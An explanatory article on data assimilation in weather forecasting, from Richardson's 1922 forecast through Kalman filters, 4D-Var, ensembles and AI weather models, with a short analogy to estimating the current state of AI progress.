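# Data assimilation and the problem of knowing the present state of AI

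## Why does a forecast begin with an estimate of the present?

Data assimilation combines observations of a system with a model's forecast of that system to estimate its state at a given moment. Meteorologists developed it for weather forecasting, where the estimate serves as the starting point for the next forecast. The Met Office, the British national weather service, repeats the process every six hours for its global model and every hour for its model of the United Kingdom. Similarly, people who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) have to estimate its current state before they can predict its future, and much of the information they would want is not public.

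In 1904, the Norwegian scientist Vilhelm Bjerknes wrote that a weather forecaster needs accurate enough knowledge of the state of the atmosphere at the start and of the laws by which one state develops into the next. He thought of finding the state as a diagnostic step and of calculating its changes as a prognostic step, as the Irish meteorologist Peter Lynch recounts in *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling* (2007). Working forecasters of the time used a cruder method that also began with a map of the present weather. They kept an index of old weather maps, looked for one that resembled the current map, and assumed that the weather would develop as it had then.

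An error in either the laws or the starting state spoils the forecast. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small differences grow into large ones, and *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time of a forecast error at roughly one day. A flaw in the model makes the error grow faster than that, and a flaw in the starting state makes the initial error larger.

Gupta and colleagues separated these effects using HealDA, a neural network that estimates the state of the whole atmosphere from 24 hours of observations. They started several existing forecast models, unchanged, from HealDA's estimate instead of from ERA5, a detailed reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Errors grew at about the same rate as before, but the forecasts lost a little less than a day of useful range. This is about what one would expect. For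 the pressure pattern in the middle of the atmosphere, HealDA's estimate was roughly twice as far from ERA5 as ECMWF's own operational estimate, and if errors double once a day, doubling the starting error should shorten the useful range by about a day. The exact loss is somewhat uncertain, since the researchers also found that the choice of reference data can move a score by 12 to 24 hours. It is still large for a field in which, according to Lynch, useful range has grown by about one day per decade.

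### Richardson's forecast

The best-known case of a bad starting state is also the first serious attempt to calculate the weather from physical laws. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist, heard of Bjerknes's plan when he joined the Meteorological Office in 1913, and set out to do the arithmetic by hand. He published the result in a 1922 book, *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*. Lynch tells the story in a chapter with the same title.

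Richardson divided the air over central Europe into columns 200 kilometres apart and five layers deep. He wrote down the pressure, wind and moisture in each, used the equations of motion to work out how fast each number was changing, and multiplied each rate by six hours. In principle he could have repeated this from the new numbers to step through the day, but he took only one step. The starting data were for 7 a.m. Greenwich time on 20 May 1910, as Lynch notes in *Techniques of Initialization*, and the output was twenty numbers, for a point in Bavaria and another 200 kilometres to the north.

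This took Richardson about two years. He was driving an ambulance in France during the First World War and did the calculations between journeys with the wounded, mostly on a slide rule, working everything out twice. The working copy went missing during the Battle of Champagne in April 1917. It turned up some months later under a heap of coal, according to *Richardson's forecast*, another chapter of Lynch's book.

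The forecast was that surface pressure in Bavaria would rise by 145 hectopascals (hPa) in six hours, but the actual pressure hardly changed. Pressure at sea level is normally about 1,013 hPa, and meteorologists call an ocean storm a "bomb" when its pressure falls by 24 hPa in a day.

The error in Richardson's forecast did not come from a slip in his arithmetic. Lynch wrote a computer program that followed Richardson's method on the same grid with the same data, and got 145.4 hPa where Richardson had 145.1. Nor did it come from numerical instability, another popular explanation, in which errors build up from step to step because the steps are too long. Richardson's six-hour step did break the relevant rule, but he took only one step, as an article in American Scientist points out.

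Richardson blamed errors in the initial winds, and he was nearly right. Surface pressure depends on the weight of the air overhead, so it changes when more air flows into a column than flows out. Normally the flows almost cancel. If 100 units come in and 99 go out, the column gains 1, but if the inflow is measured 10% too high, the column seems to gain 11. The calculation then increases the error, because it takes differences between grid points that are much closer together than weather systems are. *Richardson's forecast* estimates that a 10% error in one component of the wind makes the calculated pressure change about a hundred times too large.

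Lynch thinks the underlying problem was that pressure and wind were out of balance in Richardson's data. In the real atmosphere they stay closely balanced. Air that is out of balance oscillates in fast waves that have little to do with the weather, and Richardson had calculated the rate of change in the middle of such a wave. Lynch compares him to someone on a beach who sees the water rising by a metre per second as a wave comes in, assumes it will keep rising at that rate for six hours, and so predicts a tide of about 20 kilometres.

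Lynch tested the diagnosis by filtering the fast oscillations out of the starting data while keeping the equations and the grid the same. He gives the results for each layer in *From Richardson to early numerical weather prediction*.

| Height | Richardson, by hand | Lynch's program, same data | Lynch's program, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8 km | 48.3 | 48.5 | −0.2 |
| 7.2 km | 77.0 | 76.7 | −2.6 |
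| 4.2 km | 103.2 | 102.1 | −3.0 |
| 2.0 km | 126.5 | 124.5 | −3.1 |
| Surface | 145.1 | 145.4 | −0.9 |

*Change in pressure over six hours, in hPa.*

With balanced data, the surface pressure falls by 0.9 hPa, which is believable for a quiet day. Richardson's long time step also contributed to his error, since many short steps from his raw data would in theory have given results that were noisy but reasonable on average. But the balanced run also applied a single rate of change over six hours and gave a believable result, so most of the error came from the starting data. Richardson's own verdict, that he had made "a fairly correct deduction from a somewhat unnatural initial distribution", holds up well. It did not help his reputation at the time, and the failure discouraged others for decades.

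### State, observation, first guess and analysis

The *state* of a system is the set of quantities that describe it at one moment, and a forecast starts from it. In a weather model, the state is the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every point of a grid around the globe. An *observation* is a measurement of some part of the system, such as a thermometer reading at an airport or a satellite's reading of the radiation that reaches it.

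One problem with filling in the starting state directly from observations, roughly as Richardson did, is that there are too few of them. The global model described in Met Office slides (2025) has about 350 million grid points, with several quantities at each, but one global cycle takes in only tens of millions of observations. *Probability, Statistics and Planet Earth, I* (2017) gives round figures of ten million observations a day and a billion model variables. ECMWF now receives about 800 million observations a day, but only around 60 million quality-controlled ones become available to its forecasting system, as Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues explain in *From space to forecast*.

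Observations are also unevenly spread. Oceans, deserts and the polar regions have few instruments on the ground, though satellites now fill many of those gaps. Bannister (2001), in *DARC Technical Report No. 2*, a guide from the University of Reading, adds that different observations do not always supply independent information. Two thermometers in the same town provide less information than two thermometers a thousand kilometres apart. Every measurement also has an error, partly from the instrument and partly from the mismatch between a reading at one spot and a model that uses averages over boxes several kilometres wide.

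Many different atmospheres would therefore fit the same observations. Bouttier and Courtier (1999) call the problem under-determined in *Data assimilation concepts and methods*, a set of ECMWF lecture notes, although a few densely instrumented areas can have more than enough data. Forecasters deal with this by starting from a *first guess* (also called the *background*), which is the model's own short forecast of the present, made before the newest observations come in. For example, the Finnish Meteorological Institute's *Observations are the basis of it all* describes starting a forecast at 12:00 by taking the six-hour forecast that began at 06:00 and correcting it with the 12:00 observations. The corrected version is the *analysis*, the best estimate of the present state.

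The model makes the first guess from the previous analysis, which already included earlier observations, so information builds up from one cycle to the next. If no ship reports from some stretch of the South Pacific this afternoon, the first guess is still useful there, because the model has simulated air moving in from places where somebody did measure it. Its winds and pressures also fit each other fairly well, unlike Richardson's, because the model's own equations produced them. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* describes assimilation as slightly adjusting this short forecast, in a physically consistent way, until it closely matches the latest observations. The size of the adjustment depends on how much error meteorologists expect in the forecast and in the observations, and the statistics of those errors take up much of the subject. Without the adjustment, according to Modigliani and colleagues, forecasts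 would soon become little better than the local climate average.

Some neural networks, such as GraphDOP and Aardvark Weather, are designed to learn to forecast directly from raw observations, without an explicit analysis. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that most AI weather models still begin from an analysed state. Gupta and colleagues note that Aardvark matches ECMWF's main forecast only at the longest ranges, where Aardvark's output is visibly smoothed. These systems still use measurements of the present, but they skip the step of writing out the estimate as a map.

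### The starting point of an AI forecast

Bannister remarks that models of epidemics and economic activity, like weather models, contain unknown values, including starting conditions, that someone has to find before the results are realistic. Many forecasts of AI are extrapolations. The forecaster picks a measure of what AI can do, fits a trend to its past values, and extends the trend from the latest one. The trend takes the place of Bjerknes's laws, and the latest value is the starting state.

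Outsiders may not be able to know the present state of AI. A *released model* is an AI model that people outside its developer can use, and anybody with the time and money can test one. An *unreleased model* is one that the public cannot use, whether or not its developer's staff do. The best model may well be unreleased, in which case outsiders have no direct measurements of the most important part of the state, as when a weather forecast covers a region without weather stations.

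The inputs to AI models are also partly hidden. *Training compute* is the number of calculations used to train a model, and developers do not always publish it. *Algorithmic progress* is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Researchers infer it by comparing how much compute different models needed to perform equally well, so errors in the compute figures also cause errors in estimates of algorithmic progress.

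Suppose some AI ability doubles every six months, and the best released model is one doubling behind the best unreleased one. A forecaster who starts from the released model will date every later milestone six months too late, even if they have the growth rate exactly right. Now suppose developers begin to hold their models back for longer. Progress will then appear to slow in the public record when it has not, and a forecaster who fits the trend to that record will get both the growth rate and the starting point wrong.

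## How are scattered observations turned into an estimate of the whole atmosphere?

Weather centres compare each observation with what the instrument would have measured if the first guess were right, then move the first guess part of the way towards the observation. They calculate how far to move it in much the same way for one thermometer as for the whole globe.

### One temperature

Suppose the first guess for the temperature at an airport is 20 °C, and first guesses there have a typical error of 2 °C. A thermometer at the airport reads 17 °C and has a typical error of 1 °C. (The typical error here is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared error.) The best weight to put on the thermometer is

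first-guess error² / (first-guess error² + thermometer error²) = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

The *correction* is the difference between the analysis and the first guess. Here it is 0.8 × (17 − 20) = −2.4 °C, so the analysis is 17.6 °C.

Fisher (2015), in *Introduction to Data Assimilation*, a set of ECMWF lecture slides, derives this weight from a general weighted combination of the two numbers. The combination has to be right on average, so the weights must add up to 1. If the thermometer's weight is w, the expected squared error is w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 4, which is smallest when w is 0.8. The expected squared error is then also 0.8, so the typical error of the analysis is about 0.9 °C, a little better than the thermometer alone, even though the first guess is twice as inaccurate.

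The derivation assumes that the two errors average to zero, are uncorrelated, and have known typical sizes. If the thermometer always reads 1 °C too high, for example, this adds 0.8 °C to the analysis, and nothing in the result reveals the error.

The sizes of the errors matter just as much. If the forecasters wrongly believe that the thermometer's typical error is 2 °C, they will give it a weight of 0.5 and get an analysis of 18.5 °C from the same two numbers. The typical error of this analysis is really 1.1 °C, so they would have done better to use the thermometer reading alone, with its typical error of 1 °C. The opposite mistake is worse. If the thermometer's error is really 2 °C and they think it is 1 °C, they will expect their analysis to be off by 0.9 °C when it is typically off by more than 1.6 °C. The same arithmetic works for anything that has both a forecast and a measurement,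 including the abilities of AI models, and wrong error estimates cause the same problems there.

### A place nobody measured

A town 100 kilometres away has no thermometer. The first guess there is 18 °C, also with a typical error of 2 °C. The errors at the two places have a correlation of 0.8, so when the first guess is too warm at the airport, it is usually too warm in the town. For instance, if the forecast brought a cold front in too slowly, both places will be colder than predicted.

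The *error covariance* is a table of how large the errors in each quantity are and how errors in different quantities are correlated. Each diagonal entry is the square of a quantity's typical error. Each of the other entries is the correlation between the errors in two quantities multiplied by their two typical errors, which here is 0.8 × 2 × 2 = 3.2.

| | Airport | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | 4 | 3.2 |
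| Town | 3.2 | 4 |

*Error covariance of the first guess, in °C squared.*

The town's weight has 3.2 in the numerator instead of 4, so it is 3.2 / (4 + 1) = 0.64. The airport thermometer was 3 °C below the first guess, so the town's estimated temperature changes by 0.64 × (−3) = −1.92 °C, to 16.08 °C, although nobody measured the temperature there. The estimate's typical error falls from 2 °C to 1.4 °C.

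Corrections like this let a limited number of instruments improve the estimate for the whole atmosphere. But this one depends entirely on the error covariance of 3.2, which came from an assumption about the errors and not from any reading in the town. If the errors at the two places were unrelated, the same correction would raise the town's typical error from 2 °C to about 2.5 °C. In this example, the correction reduces the town's error only if the true correlation is above 0.4.

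The entries can also link different kinds of quantities. Pressure and wind are normally in balance, so errors in one tend to come with errors in the other. If the table includes this relationship, each pressure reading also adjusts the wind estimate. The resulting analysis is less likely to have the imbalance that ruined Richardson's forecast.

### The general formula

To do this for every quantity at once, meteorologists write the first guess as one long list of numbers, $x_b$, and the observations as another list, $y$. The analysis $x_a$ is then

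$$x_a = x_b + K\,(y - H(x_b)).$$

$H$, the *observation operator*, converts a model state into the readings the instruments would give if that state were correct. For a thermometer between grid points, it interpolates. For a satellite, it calculates how much radiation would reach the sensor, since satellites do not measure temperature directly. The term in brackets is the difference between the actual readings and these expected ones.

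$K$ is the table of weights:

$$K = B H^T (H B H^T + R)^{-1}.$$

$B$ is the error covariance of the first guess, $R$ is the error covariance of the observations, and $H$ is a linear approximation of the observation operator. $BH^T$ contains the covariances between every quantity in the model and the observed quantities, and the bracketed term adds the first-guess errors to the observation errors. In the example, $BH^T$ is the airport column of the table, 4 and 3.2, and the bracketed term is 4 + 1 = 5, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.64 as before. Course material from the University of Reading (2026) presents these equations as the basis of many assimilation methods.

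They are the update step of the *Kalman filter*, which the engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced in 1960. The filter also has a forecast step, which moves both the state and its error covariance forward in time:

$$A = (I - KH)B, \qquad B_{\text{next}} = M A M^T + Q.$$

$A$ is the error covariance of the analysis, $I$ is the identity matrix, $M$ is a linear approximation of the forecast model, and $Q$ is the error covariance that the model adds. Suppose that errors at the airport double each cycle and the model adds none of its own. The analysis error of 0.9 °C becomes a first-guess error of 1.8 °C, and the next thermometer reading gets a weight of 0.76. After a few more cycles, the weight settles at 0.75 and the analysis error stays just under 0.9 °C, because each new reading removes about as much error as the forecast has added.

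A weather centre cannot run this filter in full. ECMWF's problem has on the order of a billion unknowns, so the error covariance would have a billion rows and a billion columns and take about eight million terabytes to store. The true covariance is also unknown, because measuring the errors would require knowing the true state of the atmosphere. Fisher notes that many systems therefore use an approximate covariance, and the methods differ largely in how they approximate it.

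### From Cressman to 4D-Var

According to Fisher, the use of a previous forecast as the first guess began with Gilchrist and Cressman in 1954. A year later, Bergthorsson and Döös corrected the first guess using weighted sums of the nearby differences between the observations and the first guess, with weights set statistically.

The Cressman scheme was simpler. Its weights depended only on distance, falling from 1 at the instrument to 0 at a radius the user chose. With a radius of 500 kilometres, a place 250 kilometres from an instrument gets a weight of 0.6, whatever the instrument's quality. At the airport, the scheme would replace the first guess with 17 °C. Bouttier and Courtier object that a poor observation can therefore overwrite a good first guess. They add that there is no clear way to choose how the weights should fall with distance, and that random errors in the readings can create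 physically impossible features.

In 1963 the Soviet meteorologist Lev Gandin published a better method, now called *optimal interpolation*, which takes the weights from error covariances. It is essentially the formula above with a fixed table instead of one that changes daily. ECMWF used it from 1979 to 1996. Using every observation everywhere took too much computation, so ECMWF divided the globe into boxes and corrected each box with selected observations from the surrounding area. Neighbouring boxes used different observations, which could leave jumps where they met. The method also worked only with very simple observation operators, which made satellite readings hard to use.

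*3D-Var*, short for three-dimensional variational assimilation, avoids the boxes. It looks for the single most probable state given the first guess and the observations, by minimising a *cost function*:

$$J(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x - x_b)^T B^{-1} (x - x_b) + \tfrac{1}{2}(y - H(x))^T R^{-1} (y - H(x)).$$

The first term penalizes moving away from the first guess, and the second penalizes disagreeing with the observations. $B^{-1}$ and $R^{-1}$ make the penalty larger when the errors are expected to be small. For the airport alone, the function is (T − 20)²/8 + (T − 17)²/2. It equals 4.5 at the first guess of 20 °C, about 1.1 at the thermometer's 17 °C, and reaches its minimum of 0.9 at 17.6 °C.

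Fisher shows that minimizing the cost function gives the same answer as the Kalman filter when the errors follow a bell curve and the observation operator is linear. The cost function can also handle some errors that do not follow a bell curve. For example, some radar measurements of wind over the ocean fit more than one wind direction, and some instruments occasionally give a completely wrong reading.

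The minimum is hard to find in practice. Comparing two states gives the slope in only one direction, and Fisher was dealing with about 100 million directions in 2015, so trying out states one at a time is impractical. Weather centres instead use a program called an *adjoint*, which works backwards from the mismatch with the observations and calculates the slope in every direction at once.

The American weather service adopted 3D-Var in 1995 and ECMWF followed in 1996, according to *Fifty years of data assimilation at ECMWF*, the centre's own history. 3D-Var had two weaknesses. It treated all observations as simultaneous, and it used the forecast model only to supply the first guess, so the result did not have to be consistent with the laws of motion.

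In 1997 ECMWF replaced it with *4D-Var*, which adds time as the fourth dimension:

$$J(x_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_0 - x_b)^T B^{-1} (x_0 - x_b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (y_i - H_i(x_i))^T R_i^{-1} (y_i - H_i(x_i)).$$

Here $x_0$ is the state at the start of a period called the *assimilation window*, originally 6 hours and now 12, and $x_i$ is the model's forecast from $x_0$ for the time of observation $i$. 4D-Var searches for the starting state whose forecast best fits the observations made during the window, without straying too far from the first guess. It compares each observation with the forecast for the time it was made.

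The minimisation can also recover quantities that no instrument measured. Suppose satellite readings show a patch of moist air, and readings six hours later show it 200 kilometres further east. A starting state with calm air cannot reproduce this movement, so the minimisation adds the westerly wind of about 9 metres per second needed to carry the moist air that far.

Each step of the search runs the forecast model and its adjoint over the whole window. ECMWF only had enough computing power for this because it used an incremental version, proposed by Courtier and colleagues in 1994, which does most of the computation with a simplified, lower-resolution model and returns to the full model between rounds. Even so, Isaksen (2013) reported that assimilation took as much computing power as the ten-day forecast.

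The original 4D-Var also assumed that the forecast model was perfect within the window. This caused problems in the stratosphere, where the model's temperatures drifted steadily in one direction, and ECMWF later switched to a version that also estimates the model's errors. According to the centre's history, 4D-Var is still more skilful than any alternative tested in realistic conditions, but it remains an open question whether anybody will have enough computing power to run it on a grid of about one kilometre.

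### Ensembles and particles

Early 4D-Var started every window with the same error covariance for the first guess, averaged over a long period. But the first guess is usually much less certain near a developing storm than in settled weather, so a fixed covariance gives observations too little weight near storms, where they are most needed.

The *ensemble Kalman filter* estimates the covariance from a set of forecasts, so a centre doesn't have to store the full table. The centre runs perhaps 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states and measures how they differ. If the forecasts that are warmer than the others at the airport are also warmer in the town, the temperatures at the two places have a positive covariance that day. The filter then corrects each forecast using the Kalman formula, usually with small random changes to the observations so that the corrected forecasts still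 differ by about the right amount.

The drawback is that 50 forecasts are a small sample. Two places with unrelated errors will typically show a correlation of around 0.14 by chance, and a model with a billion unknowns has an enormous number of such pairs. Forecasters therefore shrink the covariances towards zero as distance increases, which is known as *localisation*. This removes most of the false links, along with any real ones over long distances.

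ECMWF combines the two approaches. It runs an ensemble of 4D-Var analyses with randomly altered observations and model states, and uses their spread to set the error covariance for the main analysis. ECMWF's history gives the example of Tropical Cyclone Aere, near the Philippines in May 2011. With the ensemble's error estimates, readings from land stations also corrected the uncertain area north-east of the cyclone, which helped the analysis place the storm more accurately. The ensemble uses the most computing of any part of the system, although a redesign cut its computing by about 30% while improving the results.

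*Particle filters* drop the assumption that errors follow a bell curve. They keep a set of complete forecasts, called particles, and weight each one by how probable it makes the observations. This works well for small problems, but in large ones nearly all the weight ends up on a single forecast. If each of 1,000 independent observations is 10% more probable under one forecast than under another, the first gets about 10⁴¹ times the weight of the second. According to ECMWF's history, the size of the global problem restricts weather centres to methods that assume bell-curve errors and only mild nonlinearity.

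### The cycle at ECMWF

As observations from the 12-hour window come in, ECMWF's system compares each with the first guess for the same time and place. *Behind every forecast* (2026) explains that staff and software also use these differences to find faulty instruments. If the readings from one satellite channel suddenly start to differ from the first guess, an automatic check flags them. Staff then ask other weather centres whether they see the same problem, since one that appears everywhere probably comes from the instrument.

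This check can also reject a correct reading of very unusual weather, because such a reading will differ from the first guess. Bouttier and Courtier warn that a good analyst has to recognise exceptional cases, which are usually the important ones.

The 4D-Var minimisation then runs in four rounds. According to ECMWF's history, newer observations can be added during the minimisation, so only the last round has to wait for the latest data. The result is the analysis, which is the starting point for both the long forecast and the next cycle.

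The number of unknowns to estimate has grown quickly. Bouttier and Courtier give about 6 million model variables for the winter of 1998, and Isaksen gives 80 million in 2013, corrected twice a day with 11 to 13 million observations. There are now about a billion. ECMWF makes about 60 million observations available each day, or about 30 million per window, so there are roughly 30 unknowns for each observation, up from about seven in 2013. This ratio overstates the difficulty, because neighbouring points on a finer grid are more alike, but the analysis still depends heavily on the first guess and the assumed covariances.

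The estimate is also always several hours old. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *WeatherNext 3* that global analyses appear every six hours and take about three hours to produce after the last observations arrive. The newest analysis available therefore describes the atmosphere as it was 6 to 12 hours earlier.

### Neural networks

Researchers are now trying to have neural networks learn parts of this process from data. In *FuXiWeather2* (2026), one network combines observations with a six-hour forecast to make the analysis, and another produces the next six-hour forecast from it. This cycle is conventional, but the first network learns from examples how to combine the two sources, without an explicit formula for weighting them. Both networks train on a mixture of real observations and physical simulations and run on real observations alone.

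Other methods keep more of the statistical information. Beucler and colleagues describe one that uses a generative model, similar to those that make images, to represent which states of the atmosphere are plausible. Sparse observations then narrow the possibilities. Researchers have used this method to map surface weather at kilometre scale from station readings.

Results in this area are easy to overrate because many tests use artificial observations. *FlowDA* (2026) adapts an existing AI weather model, Aurora, to turn a first guess into an analysis, and reports lower errors than earlier learned methods in most cases. Its tests used observations made by adding random noise to ERA5. Real observations are irregularly spaced and often measure something other than the model's variables, and the paper lists them as a remaining challenge.

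A more radical approach is to forecast directly from observations, as Aardvark Weather and GraphDOP do. ECMWF's GraphDOP takes in 12 hours of observations and predicts what the instruments will read next. It doesn't use analyses, even in training.

*AI-DOP*, by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, compares GraphDOP with ECMWF's physics-based model for June 2022. In the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, the two were about equally accurate higher in the atmosphere for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the physics-based model was better. Near the ground, GraphDOP's temperature error started at 1.8 °C, against 2.4 °C for the physics-based model, and stayed lower until about day four. Its surface winds were more accurate out to day ten. However, the scores come from a single summer month, GraphDOP's winter errors are higher, and the physics-based model ran at a coarser resolution than usual.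 The researchers also scored both models against instrument readings, which GraphDOP is trained to predict, and this probably explains part of its lead near the ground.

ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) reports that the centre has since built a version that runs in real time. It processes the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour steps to build an internal starting state, and can issue a forecast within minutes of new data arriving.

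ECMWF slides cite an estimate by the meteorologist George Craig that better starting states could add four or five days to forecasts, compared with one or two from better models.

For now, though, the leading AI weather models start from a conventional analysis. ECMWF began issuing operational forecasts from its AI model, AIFS, in 2025, and ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports errors 5 to 15% lower than the physics-based model's for most variables in the medium range. The slides that cite Craig describe AIFS as having "a hard dependency on 4D-Var". The ensemble version of AIFS also uses the physics-based model's starting states, interpolated to a coarser grid (*Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts*, 2026). In August 2026 ECMWF reported that leaving whole categories of observation out of the analysis made forecasts from both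 kinds of model significantly less accurate, so AIFS's better forecasting does not make up for a worse starting state.

Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 3, which runs operationally, is a partial exception. It takes in two analyses made six hours apart, along with hourly satellite images, and produces a new forecast every hour. At 14:00, for example, the newest analysis it can use is from 06:00, but the newest satellite image is from 13:00. Rasp and colleagues also trained it to predict readings from individual weather stations, but its predictions were strongly biased in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. They fixed this by adding 2,000 invented stations per hour at random locations, with readings taken from ERA5 and from ECMWF's own analyses and short forecasts.

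## How did satellites close the gap between the hemispheres?

Most of the Southern Hemisphere is ocean, so it has few weather stations and few places to launch *radiosondes*, the balloon-borne instruments that measure temperature, humidity and wind as they rise. Until the late 1990s its forecasts were much worse than those for the Northern Hemisphere, and then they nearly caught up within a few years. Satellites were the main reason. They had been sending back data for more than 20 years, but the gap closed only when weather centres learned to use the data well.

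### Two days behind

Meteorologists usually score large-scale forecasts on how well they predict the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa, roughly 5.5 kilometres up. A map of this height shows the main pattern of highs and lows. The *anomaly correlation* compares the forecast map with the later analysis, after subtracting the normal map for the time of year from both. A perfect forecast scores 100% and one with no skill scores about zero. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, count scores above 60% as useful and above 80% as highly accurate.

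In the early 1980s, ECMWF's forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere were almost two days behind its forecasts for the Northern. *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction* (Simmons and Hollingsworth, 2001) shows that a three-day southern forecast scored only a little better than a five-day northern one, and a five-day southern forecast only a little better than a seven-day northern one. By 2001 the south was only slightly behind at the same range, and much of the gap had closed in the previous four years.

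| | Northern Hemisphere | Southern Hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| Year to August 1997 | 13.4 | 19.7 |
| Year to August 2001 | 9.1 | 10.7 |

*Typical error of ECMWF's one-day forecast of the 500 hPa height outside the tropics, in metres.*

Forecast errors in metres are only useful for comparing a hemisphere with its own past, because the weather varies by different amounts in the two hemispheres. The time a forecast takes to reach a given error lengthened by about a day in ten years in the northern hemisphere and by a day in three years in the southern.

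Bauer and colleagues plot the scores of three-, five-, seven- and ten-day forecasts for both hemispheres, and the curves converge after 1999. They credit this to the variational methods (3D-Var and 4D-Var) that let centres exploit satellite data.

The score of ECMWF's single main forecast now typically falls to 60% around day eight or nine, and that of its ensemble average around day ten. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the error of the six-day forecast is the lowest on record in both hemispheres, although slower-changing weather probably helped in the south. ECMWF has since announced upgrades to both its physics-based model and its AI model, so these scores may already be slightly out of date.

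Antarctica is still an exception. *Winter Targeted Observing Periods during the Year of Polar Prediction* (Bromwich, Gorodetskaya and colleagues, 2024) puts its forecasts 8 to 10 years behind those for the Arctic, mainly because of poor winter forecasts along the coast. That gap narrowed sharply in the late 1990s and has hardly changed since.

### The data came first

One way to find out what observations contribute is to keep the forecasting method fixed and run decades of old observations through it. ECMWF did this in its ERA-40 project, which used a version of its 2001 system on observations going back to 1957. Simmons (2003), in *Observations, assimilation and the improvement of global weather prediction*, reports the resulting forecasts for Australia and New Zealand, where there were enough observations throughout to check them. The forecasts are poor in the 1950s and 1960s, improve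 a little in the mid-1970s after the first satellite temperature instruments, and improve dramatically at the end of 1978.

An international project, the Global Weather Experiment, expanded the whole observing system at that time. It brought better satellite sounders, wind estimates from geostationary satellites, many more drifting buoys and more reports from airliners, so the jump was not due to satellites alone. But the rerun shows that the observations of 1979 held enough information for much better southern forecasts than anyone was making then.

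A comparison for a single year, 1989, shows how much of that information the methods of the time missed.

| Forecasting system | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's actual forecasts in 1989 | 14.7 | 22.0 |
| 1989 rerun with a mid-1990s system | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| 1989 rerun with the ERA-40 system | 12.8 | 16.5 |
| ECMWF's actual forecasts in 2000–01 | 9.1 | 10.7 |

*Typical error of one-day forecasts of the 500 hPa height, in metres, from Simmons and Hollingsworth.*

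In the southern hemisphere, the ERA-40 system removed 5.5 metres of error from the 1989 forecasts, about half of the total improvement by 2001. The system of the mid-1990s removed none, so the methods that made the difference came in the second half of the 1990s. The comparison isn't exact, because ERA-40 also had a better collection of balloon and ground readings for 1989. But it used 3D-Var and a coarse grid, so ECMWF's best methods of 2001 would probably have done better.

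### From retrieved temperatures to radiances

A weather satellite measures *radiance*, the strength of the radiation that reaches it at particular wavelengths. Warmer air emits more, so the readings partly reflect its temperature. But each channel of the instrument picks up radiation from a layer several kilometres thick, and moisture, clouds and the surface below also affect the reading.

For years, centres mostly used *retrievals*, which are temperature profiles already converted from the radiances, and treated them much like balloon readings. But many profiles fit the same radiances, so the conversion has to take the details from another source, such as the average climate.

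Suppose a channel measures the average temperature of two layers. The first guess is 10 °C in the lower layer and −20 °C in the upper one, which averages −5 °C, and the satellite reads −6 °C. The retrieval starts from the climate average for the region, say 8 °C and −18 °C, which also averages −5 °C. To match the satellite, it cools both layers by one degree, giving 7 °C and −19 °C. A centre that treats these retrieved temperatures as thermometer readings will conclude that its first guess is 3 °C too warm in the lower layer and 1 °C too cold in the upper one. The satellite reading showed only that the first guess was 1 °C too warm on average, and the rest of the difference came from the climate average.

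Using the radiances directly avoids this. The observation operator calculates what the satellite would read if the first guess were right, which here is −5 °C. The centre compares this with the actual reading of −6 °C and spreads the one-degree difference over the two layers according to the error covariance of the first guess. If the first guess is typically off by 2 °C in each layer, with unrelated errors, and the satellite is typically off by 0.5 °C, both layers cool by about 0.9 °C. The analysis keeps the vertical structure of the first guess, which contains much more information about that day's weather than the climate average.

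Assimilating satellite radiances directly requires a method that can handle a complicated observation operator, which optimal interpolation could not. It also requires a fast program for calculating radiation, which the Met Office, ECMWF and Météo-France worked on together. Researchers first used radiances already adjusted to remove the effect of clouds. In May 1999 ECMWF began using raw microwave radiances. It used them more fully over the sea, where radiation from the surface is easier to predict, so the Southern Hemisphere benefited most.

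Before introducing an upgrade, ECMWF runs it alongside the existing system for weeks or months. Simmons and Hollingsworth list how much each upgrade reduced the error of the one-day forecast.

| Date | Main changes | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1997 | 4D-Var replaces 3D-Var | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Jun 1998 | Ocean-wave model, better use of balloon and surface data | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Mar 1999 | More model levels in the stratosphere | 0.4 | 0.4 |
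| May 1999 | Raw microwave radiances | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Oct 1999 | New first-guess error statistics, more satellite data, better clouds, more levels near the ground | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Apr 2000 | Corrected humidity analysis in the stratosphere | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Jun 2000 | New error estimates, more radiances, better land surface | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Sep 2000 | 12-hour window for 4D-Var | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Nov 2000 | Finer grid for the model and the analysis | 0.8 | 0.7 |

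*Reduction in the error of the one-day forecast of the 500 hPa height, in metres.*

The southern figures add up to 9.1 metres, and the actual error fell by 9.0 metres between 1996–97 and 2000–01. This match makes it unlikely that easier weather alone explains the improvement in the south. Raw radiances on their own account for less than a metre. They helped more once ECMWF also had better estimates of the errors in its first guess and in the observations, which determine how far each reading moves the analysis.

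### Correcting the satellites

Satellite readings have systematic errors, known as *biases*, which can come from the instrument or from the radiation calculation. Random errors largely cancel over millions of readings, but biases do not. If a channel reads 0.5 °C too warm everywhere and the first guess for that layer is typically off by only 0.3 °C, using the readings uncorrected can make the analysis worse.

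Centres therefore subtract an estimate of the bias before using the data. The estimate usually has a constant part, a part that depends on the satellite's viewing angle, and a part that depends on the type of air below. Meteorologists estimate the size of each part from the average difference between the satellite readings and the first guess. ECMWF and the Australian Bureau of Meteorology worked together on one such scheme.

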